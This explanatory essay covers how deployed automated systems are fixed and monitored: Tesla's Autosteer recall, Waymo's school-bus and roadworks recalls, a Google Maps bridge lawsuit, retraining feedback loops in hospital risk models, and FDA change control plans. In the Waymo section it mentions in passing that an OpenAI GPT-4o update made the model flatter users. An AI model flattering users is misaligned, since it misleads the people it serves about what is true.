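NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the regulator analysed 956 crashes and excluded about half of them because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would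 have had time to react to. In 111, the driver had switched Autosteer off by accident and the car left the road, and in 145 the car left a road with poor grip. Foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

When Tesla filed the recall, it listed nine warranty claims that might be related. Warranty claims are a good way to find out about broken parts such as door handles, but drivers don't file them over their own inattention. A company that relied on warranty claims would have had almost no sign of this problem.

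Tesla did not agree with the regulator's analysis but agreed to the recall to settle the investigation. The update, version 2023.44.30 for the first cars, made the visual alerts more prominent and simplified the way drivers switch Autosteer on and off. It added checks when drivers used the feature off the highway or approached traffic lights, and eventually suspended them from using it if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. The recall covered every earlier version of Autosteer, so Tesla could not fix the problem with a rollback and had to write new software.

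The recall fix reached almost all the affected cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 1,821,966 repaired cars in the first report, from May 2024, and 2,007,492, or 98.8% of the total, in the January 2026 report. About 24,000 cars still lacked the fix after two years, although their owners only had to accept a free download.

These figures count cars that have received the update and don't measure whether it made anyone drive more safely. On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the first investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons. Repaired cars had been in 20 relevant crashes, and the agency's early tests had raised concerns. Tesla said that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address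 the same dangers, and the agency wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

A company that updates its product every few weeks can fix a safety defect in an ordinary release and never call it a recall. Drivers still get the fix, but they don't get a letter telling them what was wrong, and the regulator gets no filing to check the result against.

PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in one test, with the camera that watches the driver covered, NHTSA could find no difference between the old and the new software in when the warnings began. The 20 crashes are less informative, because nobody had expected the number to fall to zero. To judge the update, one would need to compare the crash rate per mile on Autosteer before and after it, in comparable cars.

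The agency also asked Tesla how it had used human behaviour in testing the remedy. This was the right question because the remedy depends on drivers' reactions, and a bench test that confirms a warning appears can't show whether drivers will look up when they see it. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had plainly tried to do as little as it could get away with. He expected other carmakers to do the same if the agency did not respond forcefully.

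As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. Tesla's newer software has led to separate investigations, including one into how Full Self-Driving handles poor visibility, such as glare or fog. NHTSA counted nine crashes in that investigation, one of them fatal, and has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that came before the 2023 recall.

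### Waymo and the school buses

Tesla has to update cars that belong to other people, while Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, owns all of its affected cars and knows what software each one runs. If software recalls were weak mainly because some cars miss the update and because of owners' choices, Waymo's recalls should work much better than Tesla's.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped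 for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then move off while children might still be crossing.

Neither part was dangerous on its own. OpenAI suspected the same of the changes in its GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users. A regression test can catch this kind of combination, but only if someone thought to include a case where a bus stands still for long enough.

Waymo noticed the problem fairly quickly. The first known case took place on 22 September, and the company's on-road monitoring detected it without a police citation. Engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The cars kept driving during the 56 days from the first known case to the last repair, and received all 12 of the citations that Waymo links to this fault in that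 period. Going back to the software from before 20 August might have been faster, since the fault had not appeared in it, but would have meant losing any other improvements in the newer releases.

Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December, three weeks after it had finished installing the new software on every car. Unlike a kettle company's recall, which starts the repair, the filing recorded a repair that was already complete. It still mattered, because it committed Waymo to a date after which the fault should not recur.

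CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district issued a 20th citation after Waymo said it had fixed the way its cars responded to stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a later incident in Austin. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the arms were still extended. No one was hit. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The new software had correctly stopped the car, but the assistant's wrong answer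 led it to drive on. Waymo's correction covered the car but not the remote assistant, who was also part of the product.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, this time covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after the date Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

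The regulator asked Waymo the same question it had asked Tesla, even though Waymo's update had reached every car. With over-the-air recalls, manufacturers no longer have to track down each car, but they still have to test whether the new version is safe. Its safety may depend on drivers or remote staff, whom the update does not change.

### Closing a road before fixing the car

Two more Waymo recalls concern cars that met unexpected road conditions. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and attributes the incidents to the cars either failing to recognise the zones or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

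The Phoenix roadworks were planned, so someone knew the road would change, but this information did not affect the cars as it should have. Part of the remedy was therefore a better way to identify planned construction zones before a car reaches them.

Waymo restricted freeway driving without waiting for new software, began updating the cars on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. It had responded even faster on 20 April, when an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down but still drove into it. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to limit where and when its cars could drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes these limits as an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles while the company worked on a final one.

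I find this the most useful kind of control in these cases. To keep cars away from places that flood, the company needed a map it could change within hours and reliable information about which roads to avoid. It could do this without knowing why the software had misjudged the water.

### Philip Paxson and the missing bridge

Makers of public maps get much of that information from their users. A driver who finds a road closed can report it, which helps later drivers. A lawsuit in North Carolina concerns what can happen when such a report has no effect.

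On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drowned when his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge into Snow Creek as he drove home in Hickory. His family says he was following directions from Google Maps. They sued Google for negligence in September 2023, claiming that it had failed to update its maps even though people had told it about the collapse (Schoenbaum, 2023).

Their evidence includes emails from another Hickory resident. In September 2020, two years before the accident, she used the "suggest an edit" function to tell Google that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge. In November 2020, Google confirmed by email that it had received her report and was reviewing it, Schoenbaum writes. The family alleges that Google took no further action.

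Google spokesman José Castañeda expressed the company's sympathy and said that it aimed to provide accurate routing information and was reviewing the lawsuit. His statement did not explain what had happened to the report. *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), a press release from the family's lawyers, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, also lists as defendants companies that it describes as owners of the private road. Even if Google was careless, a court might find that whoever was responsible for the bridge should have blocked it. No ruling or settlement appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so the allegations about Google's conduct remain unproven.

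If they are true, Google failed to accept a needed correction, whereas Microsoft let the public put words into Tay that it should have kept out.

### When one report is enough

A map company has good reasons not to publish every correction. Users make mistakes, and some would happily close the road outside their house to get rid of the traffic. But the two possible errors have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a report of a collapsed bridge is true, D the harm from sending drivers there if it is, and C the cost of a needless detour if it is not. The company should route drivers around the bridge when

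p × D > (1 − p) × C

If D is 1,000 times C, which seems low for a possible death against ten wasted minutes, p only has to exceed about 0.1%.

With invented but plausible numbers, a single report can easily pass this threshold while being probably false. Suppose one bridge in 10,000 is out, half of such bridges draw a report, and one sound bridge in 1,000 draws a mistaken or malicious one. Then

p = (0.0001 × 0.5) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 4.8%

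About 19 out of 20 reports would be wrong, so a reviewer who published only reports more likely to be true than false would reject them all, including the one that could save a life. The sensible response is to avoid the bridge while investigating.

The company can often check the report without sending anyone, because phones with navigation switched on show where cars go. Suppose an average of two such phones cross the bridge each day, independently of each other, and none has crossed for three days. This would happen by chance about 0.25% of the time (e^−6) if the bridge were sound, and is practically certain if it has collapsed. The probability that the report is true therefore rises from 4.8% to about 95%. Snow or a holiday could also empty the road, but the evidence is strong enough to justify calling the county.

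If a bridge fell years ago, the company may have no recent traffic to compare with. It could then look for drivers who follow its directions as far as the bridge and turn round. A second report also helps if it comes from someone who has seen the place. Two neighbours repeating the same rumour are not independent evidence, just as NELL's two components were not when they agreed about persistent cookies.

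Before accepting a report that a closed bridge has reopened, the company should ask for much better evidence, such as confirmation from the road's owner or several cars that have crossed. Believing a false report sends drivers into the creek, while disbelieving a true one delays them by ten minutes. The same caution applies to Tesla's whitelist, because each new entry marked something for which the cars did not need to brake.

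A rule that closes roads readily can be abused. Somebody could report hundreds of bridges in one evening, or close the only road to a hospital, and then C would no longer be ten minutes. It would help to limit how many reports count from one account, and to make closures temporary so that they lapse unless the company finds support for them. But a closure must not lapse merely because nobody checked. In the Paxson case, according to the family, a report still had no effect almost two years after Google said it was reviewing it.

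The emails matter legally because they suggest that Google knew, or could have known, about the danger. But if a company is liable only for reports that it ignored, it can reduce its legal risk by making reports harder to send, which would leave drivers worse off. A law can avoid this by basing liability on whether the product was safe, regardless of what the company had heard. The EU's new liability rules move in that direction by treating the traffic data supplied to a navigation system as part of the product.

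## Hospital prediction models after deployment

Hospitals use software to predict which patients are likely to die or to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff can try to prevent it. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient lives, nobody can be sure that she would otherwise have died. When developers later retrain the model on the hospital's records, its most useful warnings look like false alarms. A map company that warns drivers about a collapsed bridge doesn't have this problem, because the warning doesn't change the bridge's condition and the company can check later whether it was right.

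### How a successful alert changes the records

In this invented example, a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, and 1,000 of them arrive with low blood pressure and a racing pulse. Without an alert, 300 of these 1,000 die, as do 90 of the other 9,000. A model trained on these patients' records estimates the risk of death at 30% for patients with both signs and 1% for everyone else. It alerts staff when its estimate is 20% or more. In its first year, staff treat the flagged patients sooner and save half of those who would have died.

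| | Year before the alert | First year with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 1,000 with danger signs | 300 | 150 |
| Deaths among the other 9,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Share of patients with danger signs who die | 30% | 15% |
| Share of all deaths that occur in this group | 77% | 63% |

The alert saved 150 people, but both measures of its accuracy, in the last two rows, got worse. If the developers retrain on the latest year alone, the new model estimates the risk from the danger signs at 15%, below the level that triggers an alert. Staff get no alerts the next year, 300 patients die, and the following retraining brings the alert back. Keeping the older records only delays the loss of the alert. As each retraining adds a year of data, the estimate falls to 22.5%, 20% and then 18.75%, so the alert disappears after the third retraining.

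A real model weighs many measurements and would not switch off so completely, but the problem is general. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, found that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration: the predicted risks no longer match how often the event happens. The feedback loop is hard to notice because every entry in the records is true, as were the web pages about browser cookies that misled NELL.

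The loop requires alerts that save lives, and some probably do. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of a sepsis alert called TREWS at five hospitals. When staff confirmed an alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. The study did not randomize response times, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the reduction.

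### The simulations of 2020 to 2023

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much damage the loop could do. The study, which appeared in Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2023, used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2019 and from five Mount Sinai facilities in New York between 2010 and 2020.

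The researchers changed some of the outcomes in real records. At a success rate of 5%, for example, they turned 5% of the deaths that a model had correctly predicted into survivals. They set each mortality model to flag 90% of the patients who died and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag.

In the first scenario, the Beth Israel records were divided into ten periods and a mortality model was retrained after each one. In the second, a hospital used an alert for acute kidney injury and later built a new mortality model from its records. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing it also prevented some of the deaths that the mortality model would have learned from. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury, and the alert removed between 18 and 185 of those.

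In the third scenario, both models ran at once. When staff act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction may no longer apply. A prediction therefore counted as accurate only if it was correct and still valid.

| Scenario and measure | No influence on care | Low influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: average specificity | 60% | 48% (5% success) | 41% (50% success) |
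| New model after a kidney alert: specificity | 63% | 58% (5% success) | 54% (50% success) |
| Two models at once: accuracy of kidney predictions | 45% | 44% (staff act on 10%) | 33% (staff act on 75%) |
| Two models at once: accuracy of mortality predictions | 49% | about 49% (staff act on 10%) | 35% (staff act on 75%) |

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the losses in the published version as 9% to 39% of specificity after one retraining, 8% to 15% in the second scenario, and 1% to 28% of accuracy in the third. The 39% is a relative fall, from 44% to 27%, in a period when even the unaffected model did poorly, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. It also arose at the lowest success rate, and raising that rate tenfold did not come close to raising the average loss tenfold. One reason may be that Vaid and colleagues also assumed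 some neglect, in which patients died because staff trusted a reassuring prediction, so some of the damage at low success rates may come from neglect rather than from lives saved.

Predictions can cause harm through false alarms as well as neglect. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. If the doctors believe it and give her palliative care instead of treatment, she may die, and her record will then make the prediction look correct. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) calls this error amplification and distinguishes it from the problem of prevented deaths. Error amplification leads a model to overestimate risk, while prevented deaths lead it to underestimate risk. A hospital could have both problems in different patients, and its overall death figures might still look about right.

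The same error can occur less drastically in sepsis records. Under one widely used definition, a patient has sepsis if her organs are failing and staff have taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the false alarm can be recorded as sepsis.

An earlier study by the same group, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), tested both options open to a hospital, updating a model or freezing it, on data from 31,269 intensive-care stays. When predictions had no effect on care, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only on the first two years of data. The frozen model did better, however, when false alarms were recorded as deaths.

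That result assumes, in the extreme, that doctors follow every false alarm and the patient always dies. The effect was much smaller when doctors were more sceptical. But the simulations give practical advice that doesn't depend on the exact size of the effect. Online updates that used only the latest data raised the false-alarm rate fastest, and retraining on the past year alone was also among the worst methods. In the 2022 study, Adam and colleagues tested update frequency on both patient and income records. On the income records, frequent updates did no measurable extra harm if the developers kept all the old data, but did if they discarded it. Leaving every flagged patient out of the new training data worked best.

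The 2020 study also found that AUC can fail to show the damage, as it did with the safety filters that Shire and Kim tested. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and it stayed stable while the false-alarm rate kept rising.

### An estimate from a working alert

The simulations relied on guesses about how often an alert changes an outcome. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has tried to measure this. Since October 2020, the hospital has used CHARTwatch to predict when patients on medical wards will deteriorate, and it wanted to know whether retraining the model would be safe. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Of the success rates they then simulated, 10% came closest to what they had observed.

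At that rate, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, although the changes added up over time. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, a success rate half as high had cut the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 in one step. The Toronto estimate is more informative for this hospital because it is based on a real alert and real clinicians, though the researchers still simulated the retraining. It suggests that one careful retraining would do little harm there, but regular retraining could do much more.

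### How frozen models age

Leaving the model alone avoids the loop but exposes it to changes in the world. People often cite a figure of 91% for this kind of drift. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, who paired 32 datasets with four standard types of model, which gave 128 combinations. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it at many later dates and calculated

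relative error = error at the later date ÷ error just after training

One study found that quality declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset it tested. Some models declined gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. A hospital therefore can't tell from changes in its data alone whether its model has declined.

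The 91% figure is of little use for judging medical alerts, because only four of the 32 datasets came from hospitals, and those concerned delays to outpatient examinations. The rest covered flights, share prices and the weather. The researchers also left out data with abrupt changes, such as those a pandemic might cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) warns against reading the figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

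The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called CAN to estimate each patient's risk of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied one fixed version of CAN to the records of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. It found no significant drift in performance before the pandemic. Over the whole period, however, the share of high-risk patients who died or were hospitalized fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false alarms rose by an estimated 18,288.

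The study's figures suggest that this decline came from a fall in bad outcomes rather than a loss of skill in the model. The share of all veterans who died or went into hospital fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. CAN always flags roughly the top tenth of patients, so when fewer patients have a bad outcome, more of the flagged ones must be false alarms. The fall in outcomes alone would have reduced the share of flagged patients with a bad outcome from 18.3% to about 14.5%. The algorithm identified 48% of the patients with bad outcomes both at the start and at the end. The pandemic probably kept some people out of hospital, and retraining on those years could have built a temporary pattern into the algorithm.

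Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged AI systems at one large healthcare organisation, comparing their performance in tests before release, in the first six months of use, and afterwards. None kept its original performance. Calibration often worsened before the systems got worse at ranking patients. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. For instance, if a laboratory starts delivering results two hours later, the model makes its prediction without them, even though neither the model nor the patients have changed.

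Some models hold up well. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) describes a warning system in live hospital use whose performance stayed stable through September 2025, eight months after the planned evaluation ended. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports a modest fall in AUC for a model that predicts death after surgery. Some of that fall may reflect a difference in patients, since the original test included outpatients and the new one covered inpatients.

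On this evidence, retraining on a fixed schedule makes little sense. The veterans' algorithm had no measurable drift from 2016 to 2018, so retraining it then would have brought risk for little gain. Looking for the cause of a drop in performance before retraining is better, since new weights will not fix a problem such as laboratory results that arrive late.

If a hospital needs a new version, old records can help test it. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that tests each retrained sepsis model on the same 4,067 patients and rejects any version that finds fewer than 65% of the cases. If a hospital collects such a test set before its alert goes live, the alert cannot have changed the outcomes in it. But the test set becomes outdated, as a frozen model does, so a version that has adapted correctly to new patients might fail.

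### What each remedy costs

The most reliable way to find out what would happen without an alert is to withhold it for a few randomly chosen patients. In the invented hospital, withholding 5% of the alerts would affect 50 patients a year. About 15 of them would die, compared with seven or eight if staff had seen the alerts. The hospital would learn that the true risk without an alert is 30%, give or take 13 percentage points. That knowledge would not justify the extra deaths when an alert is known to save so many lives, but withholding an alert might be justified when its benefit is still in doubt. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that withholding alerts can put patients at risk once staff rely on them. Adam and colleagues suggest a gentler version, in which doctors record their own opinion of a few randomly chosen patients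 before they see the prediction. This shows how much the model influences doctors, but not what would have happened to the patients without it.

Recording treatments makes a different correction possible. Ansari and colleagues estimate how many deaths the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In simplified form,

true risk of flagged patients = recorded death rate + (deaths prevented ÷ patients flagged)

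For the invented hospital, this gives 15% + (150 ÷ 1,000) = 30%. In a simulation where alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the recorded share of flagged patients with a bad outcome was off by about 65% of its true value. The corrected figures closely matched the true values.

Estimating the number of deaths prevented is the difficult part. Doctors treat the sickest patients most, so the hospital has to account for everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can show that it has succeeded. Adding the treatment as another input can make the model's predictions worse, because the model may learn that treatment signals danger. Leaving treated patients out of the data is easier, but it removes many of the patients with the danger signs. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, neither shortcut fully restored performance.

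Recalibrating only the output is a smaller change than retraining. It adjusts the scale of the predicted risks without changing the model's weights or its ranking of patients, so staff can reverse it by restoring the old scale. It suits a model that still ranks patients well but overstates or understates everyone's risk, which the study of four systems suggests is a common early fault.

However, recalibration relies on the same records as retraining. The model in the invented hospital predicts 390 deaths, but the first year's records contain 240. A simple recalibration multiplies every patient's odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) by the same number, chosen to make the totals match. A multiplier of about 0.55 does this, and it lowers the estimate for patients with danger signs from 30% to 19%. This is just below the alert level, so recalibration would switch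 off the alert even sooner than retraining on all the data. It would not change the veterans' high-risk list, because CAN flags people by rank and recalibration keeps the ranks the same.

Local monitoring can avoid this problem if the hospital chooses measures that its own alert does not distort. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note that experts disagree about what to monitor when predictions influence outcomes. The hospital can start with the share of patients without an alert who stay well, which Ansari and colleagues show is unaffected as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. In the invented hospital, 90 of the 9,000 patients without an alert died in both years. A rise to 180 would signal a real problem, whether the model had begun to miss cases or staff had become careless about these patients. The hospital can also track missing and late data every day, without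 waiting for outcomes. The hospital can use these measures to decide when to look for a fault, and sometimes where, but they don't repair the model.

### What the vendor and the hospital can each do

Many US hospitals get their sepsis alerts from Epic Systems, which also sells them their electronic records software. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. It performed better than the first version at every site, but its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, even though each site had adjusted the model to its own past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would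 have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. Even at Michigan's own threshold, only 13% of the patients flagged there had sepsis.

Epic can improve the model for everyone, but it cannot choose one alert level that suits every hospital. Unlike Waymo's cars, hospitals also do not all receive new versions automatically. In August 2025, three years after Epic released the second version, more than 100 organisations still used the first.

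The work for each remedy falls on both sides.

| Remedy | What the hospital has to do | What the vendor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a few alerts | Get ethical approval and watch the patients closely | Build a way to hide alerts at random |
| Record treatments | Note whether staff acted on each alert | Store the answers and use them in retraining |
| Recalibrate the output | Supply recent outcomes, corrected for treatment | Let the hospital change the scale, or do it on request |
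| Monitor locally | Track outcomes and missing data | Say which data the model needs and which version is running |

The hospital can act fastest, because it can ignore an alert or switch it off. One hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19, according to ACP Internist. The vendor usually controls changes to the model's weights, and in the United States it may have regulatory approval for some changes in advance. A hospital system that runs its own algorithm, as the Veterans Health Administration does, can both switch off alerts and change the weights.

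*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) finds that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise to monitor prediction models routinely, and that regulators encourage monitoring without specifying methods. Price points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that hospitals that do find a fault have no obvious way to share that information widely. A vendor with hundreds of hospital customers could compare their results and notice a fault that looks like bad luck at any one hospital, but only if the hospitals send in those results.

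Privacy and trade secrets hinder that exchange. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposed in September 2025 that hospitals regularly retest AI devices without seeing the vendor's code or giving the vendor patient data. Devices that stayed stable would need testing progressively less often. The hospital would still need to know which outcomes its staff had changed by acting on an alert, which it can learn reliably only by recording it at the time.

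## Medical devices that may change under a plan approved in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices before they are sold in the United States. If retraining or another change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the company generally needs to submit a new application before it can send hospitals the update. This protects patients from bad updates, but it also means that hospitals keep using a device with a known weakness while the company prepares its application and waits for a decision.

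In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make to a device and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If later versions follow the plan, the company can release them without another application.

### The law and the guidance

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, covers two routes to market. The riskiest devices need FDA approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. Nearly all AI devices take a lighter route, 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. On either route, FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't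 sell an inadequate device by promising that retraining will fix it.

The law also prevents companies from relying on a competitor's unreviewed changes to get their own devices cleared. Suppose one company retrains its device four times under a plan, and a competitor then seeks clearance on the grounds that its own device is equivalent to the fourth version. FDA would be comparing the new device with a version it had never examined. Section 515C therefore allows a comparison only with the version that FDA authorised before the changes. If the first company later obtains clearance for its changed version, competitors may compare their devices with that version too.

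FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts a plan should contain, which stayed the same when FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a company must follow its own plan once FDA has authorised it. A device that departs from its plan generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", which allows FDA to seek a seizure or a court order.

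Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has issued guidance on such plans for software, to bring national rules closer together. This guidance is the main new document on such plans in 2026. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance.

### An alarm with a plan

Suppose a company sells an alarm for intensive care. The device resembles a hypothetical example in FDA's guidance, but the numbers are invented. Its software reads heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient has become unstable. In tests, the authorised version catches 900 of 1,000 recorded episodes of instability (90% sensitivity) and raises 2,000 false alarms in 10,000 patient-days.

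The plan begins with a description of modifications. The company intends to retrain the model on newer data to reduce false alarms, while keeping sensitivity within three percentage points of the original. It also has to say how often it expects to update the device, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA recommends that the plan contain a small number of specific changes that the company can test. The changes may improve performance, make the device compatible with more equipment or serve a particular group of patients better, but the device has to keep its intended use.

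The modification protocol sets out how the company will handle data, retrain the alarm, test its performance and release each change. The engineers who train the alarm must not have access to the 1,000 test episodes. FDA also asks how the company will stop them from gradually learning what is in the test set through repeated use, and how it will prevent anyone from maliciously adding or deleting data.

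Finally, the impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. Combinations matter, as Waymo's school-bus fault showed.

The company tests each new version by running it and the original on the same episodes. Let b be the number of episodes that only the new version catches, c the number that only the original catches, and n the total. Then

change in sensitivity = (b − c) ÷ n

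standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% range. Passing requires the whole range to lie above −3 percentage points and false alarms to fall by more than chance would explain.

| Version | Episodes caught | Change in sensitivity (95% range) | False alarms | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | – | 2,000 | Sell it |
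| Update A (b = 20, c = 25) | 895 | −1.8 to +0.8 points | 1,500 | Release it under the plan |
| Update B (b = 30, c = 50) | 880 | −3.7 to −0.3 points | 1,200 | Hold it back |
| Update C (predicts instability in advance) | 900 | No measurable change | 2,000 | Apply to FDA |

Update B removes the most false alarms, and its measured loss of two points is within the limit. It still fails because the test can't rule out a loss of more than three points. FDA recommends that the plan commit the company to recording such a failure and not releasing the version. The company may repeat the test only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Without that restriction, it could keep testing until a poor version passed by luck.

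In Update C, which comes from an FDA example, the retrained model can recognise instability before it begins, which the original could not do. This may be an improvement, but the company never said how it would test such predictions, so it needs a new application before it can sell the device for that purpose. A planned change can also require a new application if the test changes. In another FDA example, a company retrains its software for recommending ventilator settings as planned, but must apply again because it had to use a different standard for judging the correct answer.

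FDA also wants companies to compare each new version with both the original and the one just before it. If five updates in a row each lowered sensitivity by one point, each could pass a comparison with the previous version, even though the total loss would be five points. Small losses could add up in the same way across Cursor's frequent releases.

A plan has weaknesses even when the company follows it exactly. If the alarm works, it distorts the records used for the next retraining, as other hospital alerts do. The reference standard is the best available judgement of each patient's true condition. FDA asks whether errors in it tend to coincide with the device's own errors, but a company can answer that badly. FDA also asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for a rollback, "if applicable". This is one question in a long appendix, so a company could get its plan authorised without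 deciding when it would withdraw an update.

### Automatic changes and differences between hospitals

The FDA uses "continuous learning" to mean any model change that software puts into effect automatically, which is broader than online learning. A device that retrained every night, tested the new model and installed it only if it passed would count, even though each night produced a separate checkpoint.

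In its guidance, FDA says it will consider plans that include automatic changes, taking into account the device's risks and the agency's own experience with such plans. It suggests that companies set boundaries on what the software may change and discuss the plan with the agency before they apply. In all six of the guidance's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer makes the change and tests it before release, and no device installs retrained models automatically.

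The number of authorised devices with a plan of any kind is harder to establish. FDA's guidance gives no total, and the main studies of recalls did not record which devices had a plan. For a particular device, the letter of authorisation should identify the plan and the public summary should describe it. The guidance also does not name any authorised device that learns continuously in use. It shows that FDA is willing to consider such a device, but not that a company has built one and satisfied the agency.

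FDA also allows a company to give different versions to different hospitals. The company has to explain in its plan which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling has to describe the version each hospital is using. The maker of the ventilator software, for example, retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies. Local versions could also be useful for software such as Epic's sepsis model, which needs very different alert thresholds at different hospitals.

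Testing a local version can be difficult, however, when a hospital has few cases. Suppose a small hospital has only 100 test episodes for the intensive-care alarm. The original and the local version each catch two episodes that the other misses, so their sensitivity is the same. But the 95% range for the difference runs from −3.9 to +3.9 points, so the local version fails. At that rate of disagreement, it would need about 170 episodes to pass. The company could combine data from several similar hospitals, but would then know less about how the alarm performs at each one.

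### An insulin pump that adapts within limits

Automated insulin pumps already adapt to their users, in a much narrower way. Insulet's Omnipod 5 reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and raises, lowers or pauses insulin delivery based on the glucose level it predicts for an hour later. The user replaces the pump, a disposable pod, about every three days, and each time the system recalculates its baseline delivery rate from how much insulin the person has recently needed. The calculation method stays the same, the user chooses a glucose target from a fixed range, and the software limits how much insulin it can deliver automatically.

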